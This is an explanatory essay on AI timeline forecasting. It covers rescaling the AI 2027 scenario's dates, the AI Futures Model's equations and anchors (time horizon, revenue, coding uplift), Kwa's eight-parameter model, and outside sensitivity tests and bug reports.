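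They used these multipliers to estimate the time between milestones. For each gap, they first guessed how long humans would need to cross it without AI's help or more computing power. They gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman AI researcher, and otherwise thought humans would need about four years to get from one to the other. They then ran a simulation in which AI's speedup rose gradually from 5x to 25x across the gap, which cut the four years to a median of about four months. An aggregate of four forecasts from FutureSearch estimated the same gap at between six and seven months.

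The later gaps depend even more on the multipliers. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that humans alone would need 19 years for the next step and 95 years for the last one. Their 80% interval for the last step was 2.4 years to a million years. In their simulation, both steps together took about nine months.

The pace multiplier comes from a period in which humans still did most of the research. It mainly measures how fast AI improved through human work, money and chips, relative to the scenario. Whether the same ratio applies to the takeoff depends on why progress has been slower than the scenario predicted.

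Suppose that at a pace of 0.65 the superhuman coder arrives in April 2028 and helps research exactly as much as it does in the story. The rest of the takeoff should then take nine months, as in the story, with superintelligence arriving in January 2029. The formula stretches those nine months to fourteen, which gives May 2029. But if progress is behind schedule because AI helps research less than it does in the story, the takeoff could take much longer than the formula allows. The low uplift score in February suggested that AI was helping less, while the higher November estimate by Lifland and colleagues suggested otherwise.

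The scenario's takeoff is also somewhat faster than its authors' central estimate. Assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027, *Takeoff Forecast* gave a median date of April 2028 for superintelligence, four months later than in the scenario. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, that median becomes December 2029, seven months later than the date in the table.

### The spacing matters more than the year

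The scenario kept 2027 after Kokotajlo's median moved later, but this matters less for rescaling than one might expect, because an error that affects the whole story equally cancels out. If every event in the story happened twice as fast, every pace score would be half as high, and dividing by the lower pace would give the same dates.

We can't detect an error in the spacing of the scenario's events from the grades so far. Suppose the scenario had put AC a year later, in January 2028, but kept all its predictions for 2025 and 2026. The grades and the pace of 0.75 would be the same, but AC would come 33 months after the start instead of 21, so the formula would give December 2028 instead of August 2027.

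The rescaled date therefore depends heavily on how the authors connected their early predictions to the later ones. Lifland told AXRP that the takeoff forecast informed when coding automation, full research automation and superintelligence would arrive relative to one another. He added that moving the takeoff to 2028 or 2029, or making it twice as fast or slow, would have required a lot of rewriting, so the team changed little. The supplementary forecasts for timelines and takeoff mostly explained the reasoning behind dates already in the draft.

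The early chapters barely test the feedback loop that the later chapters depend on. In February, the authors guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

### A single date has no spread

The formula turns one number into one date, without showing how uncertain that date is. Published ranges for the pace don't capture the full uncertainty either. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace at roughly 70–90%, which corresponds to AC between March and October 2027, but that range only covers different choices of indicators and averages. The authors' full forecasts for AC in the same update were far wider.

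| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three used the same scenario and grades. Lifland's median is more than two years after the rescaled date, and he gives a 10% chance that AC won't arrive until after 2070. A pace multiplier can't represent that possibility, because it can't account for obstacles that aren't in the scenario.

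Converting each indicator separately shows the uncertainty better. With the February scores, OpenAI's valuation alone (0.44) would put AC in March 2029, revenue alone (about 1.13) in October 2026, and uplift alone (0.17) in mid-2035. The 2035 date is not credible, since most of that low score came from a revised starting value. Still, the average of 0.65 doesn't show that the indicators, which were all supposed to track the same scenario, disagree by almost nine years.

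*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the scenario's path for the 80% time horizon with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. The scenario's horizon was 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's, and the gap with OpenAI widened between June and October 2026. Naam published this eleven days after Lifland and colleagues had put AI-driven acceleration ahead of the scenario. Real research tasks are messier than METR's test tasks, so the comparison doesn't show that the earlier time-horizon grades were wrong, but a forecaster who cares about what AI can do unaided inside AI companies would measure a much slower pace.

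Some indicators probably shouldn't affect the date. In the forum discussion of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one author relayed the objection that public salience shouldn't count, because AI doesn't improve faster or slower when the public notices it. The author agreed that it might have been better to exclude salience, which would have made the estimated date earlier. If, for illustration, six equally weighted categories averaged 0.75 and salience scored zero, the other five would average 0.90, and AC would move from August 2027 to March 2027. A grader should choose one set of indicators for judging the story and a narrower set for dating what comes next, and make both choices before seeing the scores.

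### When events leave the story

The formula still produces a date when events have diverged from the scenario, but that date is meaningless. For example, a long ban on large training runs would make the scenario useless for predicting dates, however accurate its first year had been.

Stories also tend to contain too few surprises. Lifland gave AXRP the example of a very strange event with a 3% chance of happening each month. An author who picks the most likely outcome for each month will never include it, but it has about a 47% chance of happening at least once in the 21 months to AC. Lifland thought that *AI 2027* should perhaps have included more such events, although critics would then have called each one far-fetched. Surprises can speed AI up or slow it down, so leaving them out makes the rescaled date less certain but not clearly too early or too late.

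### What the method adds

Rescaling does, however, use evidence that a simple trend line ignores. A forecaster who extrapolates time horizons relies on one series of tests, so the forecast fails if those tests stop reflecting useful work. The scenario's grade also draws on revenue, valuations, computing power and estimates of AI's effect on research. Because these measures disagree, the forecaster can see that any one of them could mislead.

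The predictions were also public before the outcomes were known. *AI 2027* said that concrete predictions, together with public disagreement from others, would make it possible "to evaluate years later who was right". This commitment limits how far the past can be reinterpreted, as the argument over public salience showed.

Grading the scenario's prose tests its claims about who builds AC, how close the competitors are and whether governments step in. No single curve can test these claims, and a model could give the right date for AC while being wrong about them. If the numbers were on schedule but the claims were wrong, that would be a reason to distrust the later dates, even if the pace multiplier were exactly 1.

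In August, Kokotajlo took his median for AC from the model and moved it one month earlier, to November 2027, because of the scenario's pace. The model's median must then have been about December 2027, four months after the rescaled date of August 2027, so he gave the scenario about a quarter of the weight. That is fairly generous for a date that comes without a spread and rests on an untested second half.

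## Building a structural model of AI progress

Kokotajlo took most of his August 2026 forecast from the AI Futures Model, a set of equations that the AI Futures Project released in December 2025 and has revised since. The equations describe AI progress at the leading company as a loop in which computing power and research labour produce better algorithms, these algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI does part of the research.

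For decades, forecasters anchored their structural models to the human brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations per second a brain performs and predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, a date he later changed to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" instead estimated how much computation it would take to train a brain, counted better algorithms as extra computation, and arrived at a median of 2050 for AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model kept the brain anchor but let AI speed up its own development. It first gave 2040, and with newer data on chips and algorithms it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. The AI Futures Model has a similar feedback loop but is anchored to trends in what AI systems can already do.

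### How the inputs combine

The modellers supply projections of the company's computing power and of its human research staff. Fixed shares of the computing power go to training new models, running experiments and running AI coders. Three relations do most of the remaining work:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

growth rate of software efficiency = research effort ÷ (software efficiency)^β

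Software efficiency measures how much better the algorithms are than they were at a chosen starting date. Experiment throughput depends on coding labour and the computing power available for experiments. Research taste here includes both choosing experiments and learning from them.

The exponent β describes how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.3, then once software is ten times as efficient, the same research effort produces only half the percentage growth. Permanently doubling research effort therefore doubles the growth rate at first, but growth is back to its old rate by the time software is ten times as efficient.

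Coding labour and experiment compute also have diminishing returns. By default, the model takes roughly the square root of coding labour, so a hundred times as many coders contribute about ten times as much. Ten times the experiment compute contributes about 4.5 times as much. The two are complements, so a company with unlimited coders would still have to wait for its experiments to run.

### Automating coding

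The first of the model's three stages ends with the Automated Coder (AC). The model divides coding into many tasks of varying difficulty, and the share that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Human coders move to the tasks AI can't yet do.

If AI could do half of all coding tasks instantly, human coders could put twice as much work into each remaining task. Total coding labour would double if extra work on one task could never make up for a shortage on another. The AI Futures Model allows a little substitution between tasks, so coding labour rises to 2.8 times its original level. At 90% automation, it would rise to 10 times without substitution and 32 times with it. These figures are upper limits because AI in the model needs some computing power for each task, though it becomes more efficient with time.

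An S-shaped curve that levelled off at exactly 100% would never reach it, so humans would always do some coding better. The group considers this unrealistic and by default lets the curve level off at 105%, so that it crosses 100% at a definite level of effective compute. AC arrives when AI, using 5% of the company's computing power, could do the coding as fast as human coders would without any AI. The 5% limit matters because an AI that needed every chip in the company to do the job would be of little use to it.

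### Automating research taste

The second stage runs from AC to the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). In the model's default settings, a top researcher (one in a thousand) chooses experiments worth 3.7 times as much as the median researcher's. The AI's skill at choosing experiments, called taste, improves with effective compute, and the AI replaces each human it surpasses. The company's average taste therefore rises slowly at first, because replacing the weakest researchers changes little, and faster once the AI surpasses most of the staff.

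How long the second stage takes depends on how good the AI's research taste is when AC arrives. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. These results suggest that the second stage will be short, although much of research taste concerns questions whose answers nobody can check quickly.

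### The feedback loop to superintelligence

After SAR, human researchers no longer contribute, and progress depends on whether each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner. Better taste raises software efficiency, which makes AI more capable and improves its taste again, but ideas also keep getting harder to find.

If computing power and coding labour stay fixed, the outcome depends on β and on *m*, the number of times research taste doubles each time effective compute doubles. Each doubling of research speed then takes longer or shorter than the one before it by a factor of

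2^(β/*m* − 1)

With the December 2025 median values, β = 0.315 and *m* = 0.248, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the one before. If one doubling takes six months, the next takes about seven and the one after that nearly nine, so the loop slows down. The earlier model behind *AI 2027* implied a factor of about 0.7. At that rate, a six-month doubling is followed by doublings of about four and three months, and infinitely many doublings would take about 20 months in total.

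With Lifland's parameters, 38% of the simulations had a factor below 1, and 17% had one at least as extreme as the *AI 2027* model's. A factor above 1 doesn't rule out superintelligence, because the supply of computing power keeps growing. His simulations gave a 26% chance of going from AC to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance of doing so in under three years.

The model covers other work much more crudely than AI research. It counts an AI as Top-Expert-Dominating (TED-AI) if, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. But nearly all of the equations describe AI research, and the group says its estimates for other skills are very rough. In August 2026 the group also began simulating the training run that a company needs before it can benefit from a new algorithm, which made very fast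 takeoffs less likely in the model.

### Time horizon as the anchor

The December version used METR's time horizon only to set the effective compute that AC requires. The modellers related past horizons to effective compute, guessed the horizon an AC would need, and used that relationship to find the corresponding effective compute. They then used the rest of the model to estimate when the company would reach it.

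A simpler calculation leaves out changes in the growth of inputs:

months to AC = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ present horizon)

METR estimates a model's horizon by timing skilled people on each task, then fitting a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. By early 2026 the tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cites a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

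In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues measured 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). They put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If AC needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, 6.2 doublings remain. At 3.6 months each, these would take 22 months, so AC would arrive around the start of October 2028.

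This date is too early for Kokotajlo's requirement, which is an 80% horizon of one year. The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon because a model has to succeed more often. If it were a fifth as long, AC would come about eight months later.

The required horizon is itself a guess. In December Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. Those two horizons are ten doublings apart, or three years at the present rate. On a natural reading of the term, no finite horizon is enough, because an AI that outperforms human coders on tasks of any length has an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches.

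For this reason the group prefers a superexponential curve, on which each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches infinity after 40 months. In December, changing Kokotajlo's curve to a plain exponential delayed his AC date by five years, to 2034. Using the faster doubling time seen since 2024, about four months, brought the exponential date forward to 2030.

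Two outside analyses suggest that METR's doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error in those completion times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but at the new doubling time this would move the forecast for AC by only about four months. A potentially more serious bias would arise if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks. The human times for those tasks would then be too short, and the true trend would be steeper than the measured one. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with the public data.

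In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking a person two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, which makes the older part of the trend a poor guide to how fast ability was improving. The similar difficulty of these tasks can't explain the recent fast growth, though, because the leading models had already passed 30 minutes by March 2025.

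Neither analysis tests whether the tasks resemble real research. Naam compared the 80% horizons expected from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with those that OpenAI and Google report for their own work. The expected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap of that size would delay AC by about a year and a half at the present doubling time. The delay would be longer if real-world horizons also grow more slowly, as Naam finds at OpenAI.

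### Revenue as the anchor

By August 2026 the group had added two other ways of setting the requirement for AC. One of them uses the annualized revenue of the leading AI developer. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, so with the index at 161 the fit is

future revenue = present revenue × 10^((ECI − 161) ÷ 15)

The forecasters guess how much revenue the leading developer will have when it first achieves AC, and the formula converts that revenue to an ECI score. If the revenue is a hundred times the present level, for example, AI has to gain another 30 points, which takes two years at the August rate of 15 points a year.

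The group expects revenue to grow more slowly than the fit implies. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the group's median estimate of current growth is fivefold to sevenfold a year. At sixfold growth, the same hundredfold increase takes about two years and seven months.

In December the group had also considered a cruder method, extrapolating revenue over time until it equals most of the world economy. Starting from $20 billion and growing 4.1 times a year, revenue passes $100 trillion around the end of 2031. Linking revenue to the ECI is better because the forecast responds to changes in technical progress. If data centre construction slows, for example, the index and predicted revenue both rise more slowly.

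But a company's revenue also depends on its profit margins and on how much of its computing power it uses to serve customers, so revenue could grow tenfold without any improvement in the AI. It is also unclear how much revenue a company should have when it first automates its own coding. Still, revenue does measure what people will pay for in their own work, which a set of test tasks can't do.

### Coding uplift as the anchor

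The group now favours coding uplift as its anchor. Kokotajlo had already written in December that it would be a much better trend to extrapolate than time horizon if the data existed. AC is defined by what AI does for a company's coding, so the uplift at AC is easier to guess than the time horizon or the revenue.

The forecasters extrapolate (uplift − 1) because it measures AI's own contribution. When uplift rises from 1.1 to 1.2, that contribution doubles, although uplift grows by only 9%. Extrapolating uplift backwards at a steady doubling rate would also imply, absurdly, that early AI tools once slowed engineers to a quarter of their normal speed. If the forecasters extrapolate (uplift − 1) backwards instead, it shrinks towards zero, so uplift approaches 1, which is normal speed.

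In the full model, the forecasters enter the present uplift and the present doubling time of (uplift − 1), and choose how widely coding tasks vary in difficulty. These inputs determine the automation curve, and the model calculates the point where the curve reaches AC. Uplift at AC is therefore an output, and in the median case it is 32.

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also describes a version that anyone can work out by hand. It treats the growth as exponential and takes uplift at AC as an input:

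months to AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median for present uplift is 2, well above the 1.04 to 1.2 that METR measured and well below the average of 4 that Anthropic's staff reported in April. He also took into account a private estimate of 1.7 by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which covers all AI research labour, not just coding.

The doubling time of (uplift − 1) comes mainly from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. (Uplift − 1) therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. But the last survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's long-term trend. The group estimated when a model that good would have appeared had the company stayed on trend, which lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on five months,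 partly because Greenblatt and Lifland thought progress was slower.

Employees at an AI company probably overstate how much AI helps them. If they always overstate (uplift − 1) by the same factor, the doubling time estimated from their reports is still right. It is too short only if they exaggerate more than they used to.

Kokotajlo set uplift at AC to 20 instead of the full model's 32, because the model doesn't account for companies using AI on coding tasks that people do more efficiently. (Uplift − 1) therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or 4.25, doublings. If each doubling takes five months, that is about 21 months from August 2026, so AC arrives in May 2028. If each takes 3.5 months, it is about 15 months, and AC arrives in November 2027.

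| Uplift | If (uplift − 1) doubles every 5 months | If it doubles every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | August 2026 | August 2026 |
| 3 | January 2027 | Around the end of November 2026 |
| 5 | June 2027 | March 2027 |
| 9 | November 2027 | Around the end of June 2027 |
| 17 | April 2028 | October 2027 |
| 20 (AC) | May 2028 | November 2027 |

As AC approaches, uplift grows faster in the full model than in the hand calculation. The model's S-shaped curve continues past 100%, so the last human tasks disappear at a definite point, and by then AI is also speeding up the growth of effective compute. The hand calculation leaves out both effects, but it also ignores any slowdown in the growth of chips and staff.

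Better data on uplift would improve the model more than a more elaborate formula would. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of working time to make an AI training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

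This trial compares two AI models, so it doesn't measure the uplift of either over working without AI. If uplift with Opus 4.6 was 1.5, then Fable 5 raised it to 2.7, and (uplift − 1) doubled nearly 1.8 times. If it was 2, Fable 5 raised it to 3.6, and (uplift − 1) doubled fewer than 1.4 times. A forecaster would need a third group working without AI, as well as more than one task. Repeating such a trial with each new generation of models would produce the trend that Kokotajlo wanted in December.

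### From one date to a distribution

The forecasters use Monte Carlo simulation to get a distribution of dates. For each run, they draw every uncertain parameter at random from a range of plausible values. The model's probability that AC arrives before 2030 is the share of runs in which it does.

The uplift formula is simple enough to illustrate this. Suppose present uplift is equally likely to be 1.5, 2 or 3, the doubling time is equally likely to be 3.5, 5 or 8 months, and AC requires an uplift of 20. The nine combinations give these dates.

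| Present uplift | Doubling in 3.5 months | Doubling in 5 months | Doubling in 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | February 2028 | October 2028 | February 2030 |
| 2 | November 2027 | May 2028 | June 2029 |
| 3 | July 2027 | December 2027 | October 2028 |

The median is May 2028. The earliest date is ten months earlier and the latest is 21 months later, so even this small example has a long right tail.

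The example treats its two parameters as unrelated, but the forecasters link some of the parameters in the real model. Simulations in which coding ability improves quickly also tend to have quickly improving research taste, so an early AC often comes with a fast takeoff. Without the link, too many simulations would combine very fast progress in one skill with very slow progress in the other.

For its August forecasts, the group ran the model separately with each of the three anchors and combined the results using weights that each forecaster chose. Uplift received the most weight. Kokotajlo's dates for AC were similar under all three anchors, which the group hadn't expected.

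### How the medians moved

With Lifland's median parameters, the main version of the model behind *AI 2027* put the superhuman coder in January 2027, while the December 2025 model put it in December 2031. The group attributes about two of the five years to the new model's lower estimate of how much AI helps with research before it can automate all coding. The old model had left out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and a bug had exaggerated how much such AI would help.

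Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added about a year to the forecast. Another year came from counting experiment compute as a limit on progress, and a fifth from new parameter estimates, mostly for time horizon. Corrections to the model therefore moved the date much more than any development in AI since April.

The forecasters' medians for AC then moved earlier twice.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
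|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early to mid-2032 | – |
| Spring 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

These are the forecasters' final views, which include personal adjustments to the model's output. In December, Lifland's adjustment was more than a year, while Kokotajlo kept the model's median.

The spring revision came mostly from new data on time horizons. The group switched to a larger set of tasks, on which METR (2026) had re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and added results for newer models such as Opus 4.6. The new estimates for individual models mostly fell within the old margins of error, but the trend through them was steeper. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

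Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon needed for AC from three years to one. If the horizon doubles at a constant rate, AC would arrive 1.6 doublings sooner, or about six months. Lifland's median moved by about as much, though Kokotajlo doesn't report that Lifland made a similar change, so the faster trend was probably the main reason both medians moved.

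The August revision was smaller. The group added the uplift and revenue anchors, and Kokotajlo moved his median one month earlier because of the pace of *AI 2027*. The forecasters also corrected the model's assumption that AI was not yet speeding up research, which had made AC arrive too early. Because the group changed the method and the data together, it is harder to tell how much of this revision came from AI improving faster than expected.

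### A model with eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and few readers can follow how they interact. Thomas Kwa of METR had summarized the model for other researchers and found it very complex and too dependent on time horizon. In February 2026 he described an eight-parameter model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*.

Kwa used no time horizon and no separate measure of research taste. The model has two equations:

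growth rate of software efficiency = (*L* ÷ (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ ÷ *S*^β

*f* ÷ (1 − *f*) = (*C* × *S* ÷ *E*)^*v*

Here *L* is human labour, *C* is computing power, *S* is software efficiency and *f* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly automation increases with further gains in ability. The exponents α and ζ set how much research benefits from extra labour and extra computing power, respectively.

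Kwa made deliberately conservative assumptions: AI never automates every task, ability never grows superexponentially, and extra work on one task never makes up for a shortage on another. In the model, automated tasks take no human time, so automating a fraction *f* of tasks makes labour 1 ÷ (1 − *f*) times as productive. That is 2 times at 50% automation, 20 times at 95%, and 100 times at 99%.

If α is about 0.2, near the middle of Kwa's range, making labour a hundred times as productive speeds research up by a factor of only 2.5. Most of the growth in research output comes from computing power, which Kwa projects to grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that.

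The model's median date for 99% automation of AI research is in 2032, though Kwa gives mid-2032 in one place and late 2032 in another. By 2035, research output in most simulations is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. This is too strong, because he reached it by trying variations on a single family of models. He built the model in about 15 hours and described his parameter values as educated guesses. He also doubted that anyone could test the model on past data, since AI did very little AI research before 2025.

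The second equation helps explain the uplift forecast. If uplift is 1 ÷ (1 − *f*), then (uplift − 1) equals *f* ÷ (1 − *f*), which is the equation's left-hand side. So when effective compute grows at a steady rate, (uplift − 1) doubles at regular intervals, as Kokotajlo's hand calculation assumes.

The equation also allows a direct comparison of the two forecasts. Kwa starts with effective compute growing about 13-fold a year, and his range for *v* then implies that (uplift − 1) doubles every 5 to 14 months. Kokotajlo's five months is at the fast end of this range. The targets also differ, since Kwa's 99% automation means an uplift of 100 and Kokotajlo's AC needs only 20. With a target of 100, Kokotajlo's other numbers give May 2029 instead of May 2028. The higher target accounts for about one year of the gap, and most of the other three or so years come from Kwa's slower growth in uplift.

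## Testing how much a structural model's date depends on its assumptions

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters and Kwa's has eight, but only a few in either model have much effect on the date. A forecaster can find those few by changing one parameter at a time. Other useful tests are swapping one equation for another, running the model on past data, and comparing it with a simpler model. Outsiders have done much of this testing and found errors that the AI Futures Project had missed.

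### Changing one parameter at a time

The most disputed parameter, *d*, is how much progress each doubling of the time horizon needs, as a multiple of what the previous doubling needed. At *d* = 1, the horizon grows exponentially with effective compute. It grows faster than that if *d* is below 1 and more slowly if *d* is above 1. Kwa, writing for METR, found that changing *d* alone could move the model's date for the Automated Coder (AC) from 2028 to 2049.

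The effect is easy to reproduce by hand. If the first doubling takes *T* months and the goal is *n* doublings away, then

months to the goal = *T* × (1 − *d*ⁿ) ÷ (1 − *d*)

The model behind *AI 2027* started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling of 4.5 months. Nikola Jurkovic, one of its forecasters, thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months of work, while Lifland thought it would need ten years. At 2,000 hours to a working year, those horizons are about 10 and 16 doublings away. The table leaves out any speedup from AI doing research.

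| Each doubling takes | Months to Jurkovic's goal | Months to Lifland's goal |
|---|---|---|
| 20% less time (*d* = 0.8) | 20 | 22 |
| 10% less time (*d* = 0.9) | 29 | 37 |
| The same time (*d* = 1) | 45 | 73 |
| 10% more time (*d* = 1.1) | 71 | 168 |

The parameters also interact. At *d* = 0.8, an eightyfold change in the required horizon moves the date by two months, so a forecaster who tested only that value might conclude that the requirement hardly matters. The same change moves the date by eight years at *d* = 1.1. In the full model, setting *d* to 1 gave AC in 2034 with Kokotajlo's other settings, but 2042 when a reader tried it on the public version.

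The result of a test also depends on the range of values tried. A high enough *d* can delay AC indefinitely, so 2049 isn't the latest date the model can give. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the computational physicist titotal, gives an example from the second of the two models behind the scenario. The scenario's forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to scores on RE-Bench, a METR test of AI research engineering on which they put the best human at 1.5. They guessed that AI scores would level off at 2.0 and reported that changing this ceiling made little difference, but they had only tried ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never match the best human. The forecasters replied that their claim was meant to cover only the range they tested, and they clarified the text.

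In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project counts the dispute over *d* among the "huge weaknesses" of using time horizon as the anchor. The dispute affects coding uplift less because fewer doublings remain. If the first doubling takes five months, going from an uplift of 2 to 20 takes 18 months at *d* = 0.9, 21 at *d* = 1 and 25 at *d* = 1.1. Uncertainty about present uplift affects the date much more. Starting from METR's lowest estimate of 1.04 puts AC around the start of May 2030, while starting from the Anthropic staff's average of 4 puts it in late September 2027.

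### Why the data can't settle the curve

titotal fitted two different curves, each with three parameters, to the 11 time horizons that METR had published. Both sped up over time, and they matched the data about equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other reached a few months.

More data will help only slowly to determine *d*. With the model's starting values, the horizons for *d* = 1 and *d* = 0.9 differ by 12% after ten months and by a factor of 3.7 after two years. The 95% interval that Cotra cites for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon spans a factor of 12. The curves take about two and a half years to get that far apart, and by then the faster one has already passed Jurkovic's goal. Measurements of many models constrain the curve better than a measurement of one. But Cotra notes that METR has few very long tasks and has often had to guess how long people would need for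 them, so the data are noisiest where the curves separate.

A recent speedup could be the start of faster-than-exponential growth, a move to a faster exponential, or a one-time gain from training models to act as agents, so it doesn't settle the question either. titotal drew six curves, each with some argument for it. Their dates for the superhuman coder range from less than a year away to never. The *AI 2027* forecasters liked this part of the critique and said it would have fit on their own blog.

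The choice of curve therefore rests mostly on arguments about what long tasks require. In one of their original arguments, the forecasters wrongly suggested that growth was faster than it looked because companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that shortening that delay brings releases closer together than the advances behind them, so the public trend looks steeper than the real one. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

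Another argument was that an AI better than people at tasks of every length must have an infinite horizon. The forecasters were unsure of this in their original write-up, because METR grades an AI on whether it succeeds, not on whether it does better than a person. titotal found the idea implausible, since even a thousand-year horizon would imply an extremely powerful AI. The forecasters now defend it, replying that a task's length is the time people take to complete it, so an AI with an infinite horizon needs only to do whatever people can do. If they are right, the horizon's growth has to speed up eventually, but that doesn't show that it has already begun to, or that each doubling will take 10% less time.

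They also argue that long tasks mostly require planning and noticing mistakes, skills that carry over from one long task to another, while very short tasks require many separate pieces of knowledge. titotal doubts this, arguing that an amateur with tutorials might manage a week-long programming job but a year-long one takes someone with years of experience, and that AI companies have far fewer examples of long tasks to train on. Neither side has measurements to support its argument. The forecasters originally gave faster-than-exponential growth a probability of 45%, and now think that was too low.

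### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

When *d* is below 1, the horizon becomes infinite after *T* ÷ (1 − *d*) months, or 45 months with the values above, regardless of the present horizon. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* reports that a Reddit user ran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

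Fifteen nanoseconds is about 36 doublings short of 15 minutes. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, those 36 take 44 months, and all later doublings together take one more month. Starting from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes therefore delays Lifland's goal of ten years by only eight months.

The forecasters replied that the doubling time depends on the level of ability, so anyone who lowers the present horizon should also lengthen the present doubling time. Extending the same curve back 36 doublings makes the first doubling take about 16 years and delays the infinite horizon by about 160 years. They are right that the test should be run this way, but the published code let people change the horizon or the doubling time without the other. A forecaster who gets the present doubling time wrong will still get an early date with high confidence from almost any starting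 horizon.

### Running the model on the past

A model that includes AI's effect on research can also be run backwards to see what it implies about earlier years. titotal did this with the *AI 2027* model, which put the speed of AI research at about 1.1 times what it would be without AI. The same equation gives about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean that AI tools were slowing researchers down by 40%. Jurkovic's own estimate was that the tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30% between 2022 and 2024.

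The cause was a bug. Lifland had meant to extrapolate the part of the speedup above 1, but the code extrapolated the whole speedup. His estimate for a superhuman coder was 8.5, so halfway there, measured in effective compute, the two methods give

√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

The published model therefore had AI research running at three times its normal speed when it should have been less than twice. Correcting this made the median date for the superhuman coder nine months later.

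The AI Futures Project conceded the error in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025). It paid $500 each to titotal and Peter Johnson, who had reported other problems. Together, the corrections, including a few of the group's own, moved the simpler time-horizon model's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. They lowered the probability of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

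With the bug fixed, the faster-than-exponential curve matched past time horizons well and the exponential one matched them worse. The forecasters said the good match was largely luck, since they hadn't checked it before publishing, and that checking would have exposed the bug.

In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi welcomed titotal's work but thought it demanded too close a fit to past data in several places. His objection seems fair for time horizons, because the earliest ones come from very short tasks that have little in common with later tasks. It doesn't excuse a speedup below 1, which contradicted the forecasters' own beliefs. Even a good fit proves little, because two curves that both fit the data can differ by an infinite amount in 2030.

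### Comparing it with a simpler model

Kwa's eight-parameter model leaves out *d*, research taste and full automation, so it tests how much the larger model's date depends on them. Most of these omissions delay the result, yet the median date for automating 99% of AI research is still 2032. Forecasters can therefore expect this in the early 2030s without relying on the disputed features, but expecting it in 2027 or 2028 requires either those features or other inputs much more favourable than Kwa's.

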